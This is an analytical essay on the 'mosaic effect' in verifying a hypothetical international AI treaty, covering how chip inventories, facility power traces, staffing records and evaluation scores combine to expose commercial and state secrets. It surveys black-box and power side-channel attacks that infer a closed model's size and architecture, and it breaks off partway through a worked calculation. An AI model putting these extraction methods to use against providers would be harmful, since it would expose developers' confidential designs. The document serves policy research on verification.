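# The mosaic effect in AI verification: what individually harmless disclosures reveal together

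## The mosaic effect and the data an AI agreement would collect

The mosaic effect occurs when pieces of information that are harmless on their own reveal something sensitive when combined. Suppose a state lets inspectors count the chips in one of its data centres, and they find 1,000 processors equal in speed to Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. The count alone doesn't show what the chips are used for. A power meter at the same site records 20 days of steady heavy load, which on its own shows only that the site was busy. By combining the two records, an analyst can make a fair estimate of the size of the training run, which neither record contains. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second, so if the chips ran at 40% of that speed, a plausible figure for AI training, the site performed about 7 × 10²³ operations. With a test score for the finished model, the analyst can also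 start to judge whether its developer gets more ability out of each operation than its rivals do.

The idea of the mosaic effect comes from American intelligence practice, where analysts warned that unclassified fragments could together reveal a secret. Officials then brought it into secrecy law to justify withholding records that looked harmless individually, and courts have often deferred to those officials.

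An agreement to limit AI development would produce many such fragments. No such treaty exists, but preparatory work has begun. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

### Who checks whom

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) defines verification as any process that lets member states assess each other's compliance with an agreement. What they must check depends on the agreement's rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), for example, proposes a detailed treaty that a coalition led by the United States and China would run. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and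 10²⁴. The imagined run above would be legal under this draft if inspectors had approved it.

A verification measure is any procedure that produces evidence of compliance, such as a power meter, an inspection or a declaration. The prover is the state or company whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the state or body that checks it. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance with their nuclear treaties, while the International Atomic Energy Agency checks civilian nuclear material as a third party. An observer is anyone who sees verification data and tries to learn more from them than whether the prover complied. Observers may include the verifier, a rival company or a third country with a source inside the inspectorate. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would each be prover, verifier and potential observer at once.

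Data that prove compliance usually reveal other things too, so they serve both verification and spying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) presents a formal model in which one state may arm in secret and another tries to catch it. The first state can stay closed, leaving the second to rely on spies, intercepted communications and satellites, or it can admit inspectors, allow overflights or submit reports. Openness makes the rival more likely to detect cheating, but it may also leave the monitored state worse off if the deal collapses into war or an arms race. For example, inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also see how to attack it. A workable deal needs enough transparency for one side and enough security for the other. If no level of openness provides both, the two states keep arming, even though a deal would leave both better off.

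Their historical cases support this fairly well. By their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the findings against Saddam Hussein's regime, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, limits on building capital ships succeeded where broader limits failed because espionage alone could verify compliance, so no country had to admit inspectors.

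Coe and Vaynman also mention in passing that voluntary reports may allow unintended inferences about things a state did not disclose, which is the mosaic effect under another name. But their model represents openness as a single variable. In an AI agreement, two packages of measures could give the verifier the same chance of catching a violation but expose very different information, depending on which records an observer can link.

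### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes what a verifier of large-scale AI might collect, where "large-scale" means thousands of high-end chips working for months. The prover first declares which large clusters of chips it owns and what it used them for. The verifier must then confirm four things: that the declared work happened as declared, that it followed the rules, that the known clusters did no other substantial work, and that no hidden clusters exist. A "layer" is a set of similar methods that could, if fully built, confirm all four.

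| Layer | What it collects | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Logs of a chip's activity, and signed certificates of the code, data and model behind a result | Confirm declared work and reveal undeclared work |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips, servers or racks exchange | Compare actual traffic with the declared work |
| Analog sensors | Power draw, temperature, electromagnetic readings | Check that declared work accounts for all the computing done |
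| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | Learn of violations from people who took part or saw them |
| Interviews | Staff answers to questions within an agreed scope | Find inconsistencies in the prover's account |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals, cyber operations | Find violations without the prover's cooperation |

How much data a given layer collects depends a good deal on its design. A network tap, for instance, need not store the traffic that passes through it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing taps on every information-carrying wire between a data centre and the outside world. These taps would compute only hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data. An auditor could later demand the original data for a chosen fingerprint and have a privacy-preserving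 facility check it for compliance. Sensors also vary in how much they collect, since "power readings" could mean a monthly electricity total or a second-by-second trace. Even high-level measurements such as power draw may help to distinguish training a model from its everyday use.

Baker and colleagues want the layers to overlap, so that a violator who fools one still has to fool the rest. This overlap helps catch violators but makes secrecy harder to maintain. A power trace, a traffic log and an engineer's interview about the same training run can contradict a false declaration because each covers a different aspect of the run. For the same reason, an observer who obtains all three can use each to fill the gaps in the others.

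An agreement need not send raw data straight to a rival. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, declarations about chip use pass through technology that tests secret material and reveals very little, perhaps only a pass or a fail. But they expect a determined state to be able to get round the on-chip and off-chip layers until much more research is done, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise find many of the ideal technical solutions not yet feasible and suggest that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace them. An agreement signed soon would therefore rely heavily on people. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that people notice what is around them and recall it later, while programmers can design code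 to store and transmit only what the job requires.

### Inventories, staff records and test scores

Simpler records would accompany the six layers, and some of them would exist from the first day.

Chip inventories and shipment records come first, because a verifier cannot monitor chips it has not found. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-technology version in which foreign inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Shipment records extend the count back to the factory. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers even small clusters, forbidding any larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Anyone with a complete register on those terms could work out a country's AI computing capacity just by adding up the entries.

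The same draft requires a report before every training run above 10²² operations, including all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total operations. To protect this information, technical staff get supervised access with logging, and inspectors may not carry storage devices or data out of the facility. But the treaty's technical body also shares information about declared runs with the United States and China to support their own verification efforts, so the protections restrict copying more than they restrict what people can learn.

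Records about staff matter most where an agreement restricts research as well as computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 candidate mechanisms, many of which would generate information about people and their work. High-risk organisations might periodically submit statements from five or more employees in different divisions, each asserting that no banned research is under way. They might keep meeting notes, code changes and logs of computing jobs for inspectors to request. Intelligence agencies might search financial data for signs of hiring or chip rentals. Inspectors who have to choose interviewees from the right divisions need to know who works there, so some form of staffing declaration is hard to avoid.

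Evaluation scores, the results of standard tests of a model's abilities, can help detect violations of an agreement. If the agreement has frozen both computing and research, a marked improvement in a model's scores suggests that somebody has broken one of the two limits. Scher treats such a gain only as grounds for further investigation, because the field cannot yet predict well how a developer's inputs translate into a model's abilities. For the same reason, an observer who compares a rival's scores with its operation counts gets only a rough sense of how good the rival's methods are, which is far less than knowing the methods themselves.

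### What an observer would want to know

Companies and states have different things to lose. Harack puts the contrast simply: companies fear that competitors will get at the insights behind their advantage, while states fear that other states will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems. The commercial secrets at stake are these:

- **Architecture:** the design of the model, including its size and internal structure.
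- **Training data volume:** how much material the developer trained it on.
- **Batch size:** how many examples the model processes between one adjustment of its internal values and the next.
- **Efficiency:** how much ability the developer gets from a given amount of computing, and how close to full speed it runs its chips.
- **Pace of experiments:** how many trial runs the developer makes and how fast it follows up the good ones.

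The state secrets are broader and mostly concern potential:

- **Total capacity:** the computing power available in the whole country.
- **Bottlenecks:** whichever input, for example electricity, chips or skilled staff, holds back further growth.
- **Speed of mobilisation:** how quickly the state could turn its civilian data centres to a military purpose or a crash programme.
- **Sites doing national-security work:** which facilities serve the armed forces or the intelligence agencies.

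The first list deliberately omits model weights, the internal values that training produces. They are probably a developer's most valuable secret, but a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more, so a thief would have to copy them and could not reconstruct them from power readings and staff lists. Each listed item is a number, a design choice or a location, which an analyst can narrow down from several kinds of evidence. These items can also be valuable out of proportion to their size. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to secure. The pace of experiments is also revealing. Practitioners report that many ideas work in small trials and then fail at scale, so a rival who sees which trials a company enlarged learns something about which ideas survived.

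Specialists do not fully agree on how sensitive some of this data is. Baker and colleagues rate declarations of who owns which chips as less sensitive than declarations of how the owners use them, since the latter contain weights and algorithms. They add that the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite the risk of targeting. Harack and colleagues are more concerned about disclosing locations. If armed forces come to see AI chips as a crucial part of their strength, they will not want a verifier to know where all the chips are, and even short of war, the list would help an attacker plan a cyber operation. Both judgements seem reasonable for a list of locations taken alone, but they apply less well once an observer also has shipment dates and power readings for every site on the list.

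### Exposure and baseline

To compare such cases, we can measure exposure, which is how far an observer's uncertainty about a named secret falls after they see the data. In the opening example, suppose the analyst at first believed only that the training run used between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a hundredfold range. The chip count and the power record together narrow this to between 5 × 10²³ and 10²⁴, a twofold range. The exposure from these two records is large for the size of the run but almost none for the batch size. The secret has to be named because how much a record reveals depends on which secret is in question.

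The baseline is what the observer already knows or can infer without any verification data. If satellite images and company announcements had already narrowed the run to a fourfold range, the same two records would at most have halved that range. Harack and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a measure does not reduce the prover's security because a rival's intelligence agencies can be expected to have already uncovered everything it might accidentally reveal. The capital-ship treaties were close to that situation. Baselines also differ between observers. A major intelligence service starts out knowing far more than a foreign competitor, so records that add little to the service's knowledge can add a great deal to the competitor's.

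Anyone approving a package of verification measures will be tempted to score each measure separately for sensitivity, as people usually do with security risks. The design of an agreement depends on two questions. The first is whether this procedure misleads by passing measures that are safe alone but revealing together. The second is whether anyone can cap the total exposure and keep to that cap as measures are added and the observer's baseline improves.

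## Listing what an observer could hold, from public sources and from verification

Only what verification data add to the baseline counts as exposure, so an assessor has to establish the baseline first. For AI it is already high. People with no privileged access publish estimates of how much computing power individual data centres hold, which developers use it and how large the leading closed models are. (A closed model is one whose developer sells access to it but keeps its weights and design private.)

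### Estimating a data centre from outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group estimates the power, computing capacity and cost of large AI data centres. The group's analysts find the sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then study each one using images, permits and company statements.

The images are useful mainly because they show the cooling equipment. AI chips give off so much heat that operators usually put cooling units around the building or on its roof, where a satellite can photograph them. Analysts count the units and their fans and compare them with manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products. They use this to work out how much heat the site can remove, and from that its IT power, the electricity its computing equipment can draw. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre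 fans each. Epoch AI used its model to estimate their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

An observer can also use permits to estimate a site's power. Data centres keep diesel generators for power cuts, and American operators normally need an air-quality permit to run them. The permit gives the number and size of the generators, whose combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand. The application may also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Companies sometimes disclose a site's power or chip count themselves.

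To estimate computing capacity, the analysts divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. If they don't know the chip type, they infer it from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. They then convert the total into H100-equivalents based on the chips' speed with 8-bit numbers. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, twice its speed with 16-bit numbers. They assume a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, about two thirds of it for servers and networking.

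The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, shows how the evidence can be combined. Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's total power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Its current listing puts the whole site at 824 megawatts of IT power and about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. A reader can roughly reproduce the H100 figure from the power figure. An Nvidia GB200 chip uses about 2,090 watts, including its share of the other equipment, and is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. If the site held only these chips, 824 megawatts would run about 394,000 of them, equivalent to about a million H100s. The site would have cost about $31 billion at Epoch AI's standard rate.

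Epoch AI estimates that its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Some errors have been much larger. When its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, their model returned 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious outside fans, so analysts can't estimate their power from visible cooling equipment.

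Coverage is a bigger limitation than accuracy. Epoch AI estimates that its list of 96 sites contains 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States. Sites under 100 megawatts often escape notice, and many governments don't put permits online. Public sources therefore reveal much more about an American site than about a typical site elsewhere. If the United States and China submitted equally detailed declarations, a reader who otherwise relied on public sources would probably learn more from the Chinese one.

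### Working out who uses the chips

A developer may rent its chips or share them with the rest of a large company, so an observer can know what a site contains without knowing who uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how the group attributes computing capacity to five leading developers.

OpenAI is the easiest case because it has disclosed its total power, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after an installation delay of half a quarter to two quarters. From the power figures and this assumption, it estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. As a check, it made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion in 2025, and got 1.64 million. The two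 estimates rely on largely different evidence, so their agreement is a good reason to trust the result.

Anthropic had made no such disclosure for 2025, so the analysts took its power figure from a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. The public baseline therefore already includes one developer's estimate of another's power capacity.

Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips, but outsiders can't easily tell how many go to their AI laboratories and how many to advertising, search or cloud customers. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning capacity serves its cloud business. From this and weaker evidence, Epoch AI infers that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, uses between 32% and 67% of Google's working chips. Epoch AI calls its estimate of Meta's equivalent share "vibe-sy".

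Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the results as ranges. Dividing the top of each range by the bottom shows how much uncertainty verification data could still remove.

| Developer | Median estimate, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
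| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

### What customers can infer about a closed model

Anyone who pays for access to a closed model can send it prompts and study the replies. Three studies from 2026 used this access to estimate models' size or design.

The most technical of these is NightVision, an attack from July that Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*. It aims to recover a model's hidden dimension, depth and parameter count. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from a much shorter internal list of numbers. The hidden dimension is the length of that list, depth is the number of layers,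 and the parameter count is the total number of weights.

The attack on the hidden dimension works because a table of the model's scores, with a row for each prompt and a column for each token, cannot have more linearly independent rows than the hidden dimension, however large the table is. Older attacks could fill the table easily through features of the commercial interfaces, which providers have since restricted. NightVision needs only the probability of the one token that the model outputs. The attackers send odd mixtures of scripts, emoji and Braille, which make the next token hard to predict, and repeat each prompt up to a million times. They keep the tokens that turn up under most of the prompts, build a table from those, and look for the point where more rows stop adding information.

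The attackers use timing to find the other two numbers, the depth and the parameter count. For a long prompt, the delay before the first token is roughly proportional to the product of the depth, the hidden dimension and the square of the prompt's length. The attackers calibrate this relationship on open models, whose designs are public, and solve for the target model's depth. They then calculate its parameter count by assuming a typical internal layout.

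The attack's estimates of the hidden dimension were off by an average of 23% across 32 open models. It found the exact value for four models and came within 10% for twelve. Even when the attack was given the true hidden dimension, its errors in depth and parameter count averaged about 53% for models above three billion parameters. For smaller models, the error was often above 100%. An attack typically used about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million. A government or a large rival could afford that. On one eight-billion-parameter model, however, even the largest budget did not yield enough data to locate the hidden dimension. The largest model tested had only 30 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether the attack works on leading commercial models.

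A much cheaper approach is to test what a model can recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses facts that nobody can work out by reasoning, such as the founding year of an obscure museum. A model that answers correctly must have stored the fact, and each parameter can store only a few bits. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, removed 89 ambiguous ones, and tested 93 open models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 16 percentage points. Anyone can use that relationship to estimate a closed model's size from its score.

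The estimates are rough. When Li predicted each open model's size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the actual size. The 90% range extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Even this range may be too narrow, because very few of the open models have a trillion parameters or more.

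Refusals also distort the results, because a model that refuses to answer gets the same score as one that lacks the fact. The study estimates Claude Opus 4.8 at 236 billion parameters and the earlier Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and treats such figures as lower bounds. Li revised the study, first published in April, after two outside researchers found that the scoring did not match its description and that the estimates for leading models depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. The figures above come from the revised version, which does not penalize wrong answers.

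The third study, *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026), measures how often a model correctly continues fragments of 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, instead of testing it on trivia. Practically every developer's training data contain these works, so Nikolić argues that models differ in recall mainly because they differ in size. The study covered 19 open "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. When Nikolić held out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size. Testing one model takes 123,000 short prompts and a few million tokens, a tiny fraction of what NightVision uses.

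Many large models instead have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each token. Nikolić gives only a lower bound for the size of these models. The bound held for all 16 open models of this kind, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size, with no obvious way to tell how close it is for a given model. Closed models may have either design, so Nikolić gives only lower bounds for them too, of 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. Both fall below Li's ranges for the same models, which start at about 500 billion and 334 billion, so they neither contradict nor narrow those ranges.

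For a leading closed model, an observer can start with a size range spanning about a factor of ten. A verification record that contained the parameter count, or even the size of the weights file, would remove nearly all of that uncertainty.

### Power readings at the chip and at the meter

What a power sensor reveals depends on where it sits and how often it takes a reading. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, 2025) surveys attacks on many kinds of device and reports that power traces have revealed encryption keys, the designs of AI models and confidential inputs to those models.

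A sensor on the chip itself reveals the most. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used the power and temperature readings that Nvidia's software offers to ordinary users. They ran language models on an A40, a data-centre chip, and recorded two-minute traces at about seven readings a second. They then trained a classifier to identify each model from its traces, using 100 traces per model.

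On eight public models from four families, the classifier identified the right family 89% of the time on average. It also distinguished models within a family without error, using their number of layers or attention heads (the parallel units within a layer that relate tokens to one another). On nine models the team had built, it always identified the number of heads. Running other jobs on the same chip reduced accuracy only slightly.

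The classifier achieved these percentages by choosing among models it had trained on, and one of the families in which it scored 100% had just two members. It could not have described a design it had never encountered, as an observer of a secret model would want it to. The largest public models in the test had about three billion parameters, and each fit on one chip and was answering prompts rather than training. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore show that fast readings from a chip carry information about a model's design, but not that anyone could recover the design of a leading model that runs on thousands of chips.

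A verifier is more likely to put its meter on the cable that supplies a rack or a whole building, where the operator can't easily tamper with it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what such a meter could detect. In large-scale training, all the chips compute at once, drawing high power, and then exchange results at lower power before starting again. This cycle takes about a second and appears in the site's power draw as a steady rhythm called the iteration cadence. Chips that answer users' requests produce no single rhythm, because the mix of requests changes constantly.

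The rhythm of a real training run drifts because every cycle has to wait for the slowest chip. Kimpson and colleagues therefore split the power trace into 16-second pieces, measure the strength of each frequency in each piece, and look for a strong frequency that changes only slowly from one piece to the next. When the operator did not try to hide the training, this method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

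The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, and averaging over a full second had almost the same effect. Averaging the readings until the cadence disappeared would protect the prover, but it would also ruin the test for hidden training.

At the minimum setting, a meter that reads twice a second cannot distinguish 1.2 cycles a second from 0.8, because both produce the same pattern of readings. The detector still works, because detection only requires finding a rhythm. An observer who wanted the true cadence would have two candidates, and a faster meter would show which was right. A verifier that only needs detection therefore has a reason not to install a faster meter than the task requires.

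Even the true cadence reveals little by itself. It depends on model size, batch size, how the developer divides the work among chips, the network and the chip type, so many different runs could share the same cadence. Kimpson and colleagues do not try to infer any of these from the cadence, which is informative mainly to someone who can combine it with other records. A continuous trace would also show when heavy loads begin and end, which an observer could use to start judging the pace of a developer's experiments.

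All the power data in this study are simulated. The model of training power is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the model of ordinary use themselves and did not check it against real traces. They also list other loads that can produce a similar rhythm, such as large batches of evaluation work. The results on both detection and leakage remain predictions until somebody meters a working multi-chip site.

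Slower readings reveal much less. A monthly electricity total shows how busy the site was on average, but not its cadence. Epoch AI already puts typical use at 60% to 80% of capacity, so for a site of known capacity the total would only place it within or near that range. Kimpson and colleagues also note, citing a separate study, that energy use does not closely bound the amount of computing if the operator is trying to mislead the verifier.

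### Chip inventories and shipment records

Since a complete inventory gives away the prover's total capacity, the exposure depends on how well the observer could already estimate that total.

Google is a useful test because its public baseline is so detailed. Epoch AI estimates the company's whole stock at 4.98 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 4.25 to 5.85 million. A complete inventory would replace that range with an exact number, which is a modest gain, and would help even less in estimating DeepMind's capacity. If the inventory confirmed Epoch AI's central estimate of 3.42 million H100-equivalents in working order, DeepMind's capacity could still be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.3 million, because its share could be anywhere from 32% to 67%. Public sources alone give a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million.

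A declaration of which teams use the chips would remove most of the remaining uncertainty. The calculation therefore supports Baker and colleagues' judgement that declarations of use are more sensitive than those of ownership, at least where the baseline is this good.

Google's case does not generalise to every prover. Epoch AI estimates that its list of sites omits more than half of the world's AI capacity. An outsider might first learn that a small or secluded data centre exists from an inventory. A national inventory therefore mostly exposes the sites that satellites and permits have missed, which may well include those doing national-security work.

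Epoch AI has to assume that chips begin work between half a quarter and two quarters after their sale. Shipment records with delivery and installation dates would show the actual delay and whether it was shrinking, which would help an observer estimate how quickly a state could expand its computing capacity in a crisis. The records might also show which suppliers the state depends on.

Nobody working on AI verification seems to have measured the leakage directly, for example by giving analysts shipment records and scoring what they infer. Epoch AI's estimates are the nearest substitute, but they measure the baseline rather than the effect of the records. Research on trade data outside AI may contain something closer.

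### Staffing declarations

The more detailed a staffing declaration is, the more it reveals. An observer learns little from a total headcount. A breakdown by team shows what the organisation considers important, and a yearly series of breakdowns shows how its priorities are changing. With a list of names, a rival company also knows whom to recruit, and a foreign intelligence service knows whom to approach.

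The evidence is weakest for staffing news, but Epoch AI provides an example of how analysts use it. Epoch had few hard numbers when it estimated what share of Meta's chips went to the company's AI laboratory, but it knew that Meta had turned sharply towards advanced AI in 2025 and hired many leading researchers. Partly because of that change of direction, it put the laboratory's likely share at 45% for 2024 and 51% for 2025. The staffing news had only a small effect on the estimate, and the analysts said openly that they were guessing.

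That anecdote concerns public news and does not measure what a confidential staff list would reveal. An assessor who needs a number for this item must produce one, perhaps by giving analysts a real or invented staff list and comparing their estimates with those of a group with only public information.

### Evaluation scores

Besides helping to detect violations, test scores reveal something about a model's size, and the amount depends on what the test measures.

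Li compared the published scores of open models with their parameter counts. The figures below give the share of the variation in scores explained by the logarithm of parameter count.

| Test | What it measures | Open models compared | Variation explained by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Recall of short facts | 10 | 90% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30 | 71% |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 25 | 69% |
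| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science problems | 30 | 52% |

A score on a factual test is therefore a fairly good guide to a model's size, although the figure for SimpleQA is based on only ten models. Scores on reasoning tests are a poorer guide because developers keep improving the reasoning of models of the same size. On GPQA Diamond, scores for models of a fixed size rose by about two percentage points a month, so a given score might come from a year-old large model or a much smaller new one.

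If an agreement is meant to detect gains in dangerous abilities, its designers can probably leave out tests of obscure facts and so reveal less about the model's size. This choice matters mainly for unreleased models, because developers already publish many scores for models on sale and anyone can run the remaining tests.

A model's full answers would reveal more than its scores. Li took rare facts that two models had both got wrong and counted how often their wrong answers matched. They matched about 30% to 55% of the time for models that appear to share weights, and typically zero for models from different companies. An observer with the answers could therefore learn whether a developer had trained a new model from scratch or adapted an old one. Some comparisons involved fewer than ten shared errors, so individual verdicts are uncertain.

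What a verifier could learn also depends on its means of access. An inspector who could obtain or adjust the scores for every token could measure the hidden dimension with older attacks that commercial providers have blocked. Ellis and colleagues calculate that NightVision needs 12 to 190 times as many tokens as one of those attacks to reach similar accuracy. An evaluation that returns only text would prevent the older attacks.

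### What each item reveals alone

The table lists each item as if an observer held it alone. "No measurement" means only that the AI studies above offer none, not that the item is safe. The entries for power traces may become outdated, because analysts with better methods may later extract more from a stored trace.

| Data item | Purpose in verification | What it reveals alone | Strength of evidence |
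|---|---|---|---|
| Fast power and temperature readings from a chip | Check the declared work on that chip | Which of several known models is running, including its layers or attention heads | Moderate for small models: real hardware, but one chip, no training runs and no unknown designs (Chaudhuri and colleagues) |
| Facility power, two or more readings a second | Detect undeclared training | That a load with a training-like rhythm is running, its approximate cadence, and when it starts and stops | Weak to moderate: simulated data only (Kimpson and colleagues) |
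| Monthly electricity total | Compare energy use with declared work | How busy the site was on average | No measurement of leakage; probably little beyond the baseline |
| Chip inventory | Identify the chips to monitor | Total capacity, and the existence of sites that public sources miss | Strong for capacity, which follows by addition; no measurement for other secrets |
| Shipment records | Confirm that the inventory is complete | Growth in capacity, speed of installation and perhaps dependence on suppliers | No measurement; Epoch AI's public estimates are the nearest substitute |
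| Staffing declaration | Choose interviewees and check for banned research | Size and priorities of teams, and possible targets for recruitment | No measurement; one anecdote from public news |
| Scores on factual tests | Track changes in a model's abilities | Approximate parameter count | Moderate: a close relationship, but few models for the standard test (Li) |
| Scores on reasoning tests | Detect gains that suggest a violation | Ability, with only a loose indication of size | Moderate: 25 to 30 open models per test (Li) |
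| Full answers to factual tests | Let the verifier check the scores | Whether two models probably share weights or ancestry | Weak to moderate: clear differences between groups, but few shared errors in many pairs (Li) |

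## Working out what the data reveal together

An assessor can find what several records reveal together by treating them as a set of equations. Each secret is an unknown, and each record gives a value, a range or a relationship between unknowns. The assessor then checks which secrets have only one possible value and how wide a range remains for the others. For AI training, this needs no special access because the formulas are public, and the math is no harder than multiplication.

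### The formulas

The amount of computing in a training run is the product of four quantities:

> compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. They fall short mainly because they wait for memory and for each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills gaps in its database of AI models, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs.

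The size of the model and the amount of training data lead to the same total by another route:

> compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are those the model uses for each token, which means all of them in a dense model but only some in a mixture-of-experts model. The 6 is approximately the number of operations each active parameter needs per token: one multiplication and one addition when the model reads the token, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the parameter. The formula leaves out part of the work of relating tokens to one another, but that part was only about 2% of the total in the main training stage described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Epoch AI prefers this second formula when it has the inputs, because the first usually requires a guess about utilisation.

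The third formula counts steps, where a step is one adjustment of the model's parameters:

> steps = iteration cadence × time

The inference relies on each training step producing one cycle in the power draw. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) represents training this way, with the high-power phase filling 55% to 80% of each cycle.

Finally, the batch size is the number of training tokens divided by the number of steps.

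Suppose that verification data give an observer the number of chips, their type, the length of the run and the cadence. Six quantities are still unknown: compute, utilisation, active parameters, tokens, steps and batch size. The four formulas connect these quantities, so the observer needs two more facts to work out all six. Any two will do, as long as neither can be derived from the other. For example, the observer could use estimates of utilisation and active parameters, or of utilisation and the number of training tokens.

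This matters to a prover deciding what to withhold. If the prover keeps the model's size secret but declares the number of training tokens, an observer with a fair idea of its utilisation can calculate the number of active parameters. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, anyone who combined a run's reported total operations with the chip count and running time would learn the developer's utilisation, one of the commercial secrets listed earlier.

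### A hypothetical run

The run below is invented, with round numbers that are plausible for a large developer.

| Input | Value | Where an observer could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | Chip inventory |
| Peak speed | 10¹⁵ operations a second | Chip type in the inventory and the manufacturer's specifications |
| Time | 90 days (7.8 million seconds) | Start and end of the heavy load in the power record |
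| Utilisation | 40% | Middle of Epoch AI's typical range |
| Iteration cadence | 0.5 a second | Fast power readings for the site |
| Active parameters | 10¹² | Probing of the finished model from outside |

Power readings can serve as a check on the inventory. To estimate how much power a set of chips needs, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's rated power by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other facility loads. By this method, 100,000 H100s, each rated at 700 watts, would draw about 138 megawatts at peak. A much lower reading would suggest that some of the chips were idle or missing.

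The chip type matters too. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports tests in which each of 12,288 chips delivered 1,060 trillion useful operations a second. That is more than two and a half times the rate per chip in the invented run, so guessing the wrong chip could by itself make an observer's estimate badly wrong.

The power record shows when the run started because many chips begin work at the same moment. Scher and Thiergart note that the start of a training run may appear as a simultaneous jump in energy use, network traffic and memory use. The assumed pace of one step every two seconds is also ordinary. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), a paper on protecting power grids from swings in the clusters' power use, gives a range of one to ten seconds per step.

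The number of active parameters is the hardest input to obtain. Li's test of obscure facts tracks a model's total parameters better than its active ones, and the timing attack by Ellis and colleagues has not been tested on working mixture-of-experts services. Prices and response speeds are a more direct guide, because the cost of producing each token depends mostly on the active parameters. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models how a service's speed and cost depend on the size of the language model and the hardware. For two versions of Meta's Llama 3, the fastest ordinary services ran within a factor of two of the predicted speed. But *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) finds that models with similar numbers of active parameters can carry different prices, partly because providers set their prices by looking at one another's. An observer would therefore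 have to treat 10¹² as a rough figure.

With these inputs, the calculation takes four lines:

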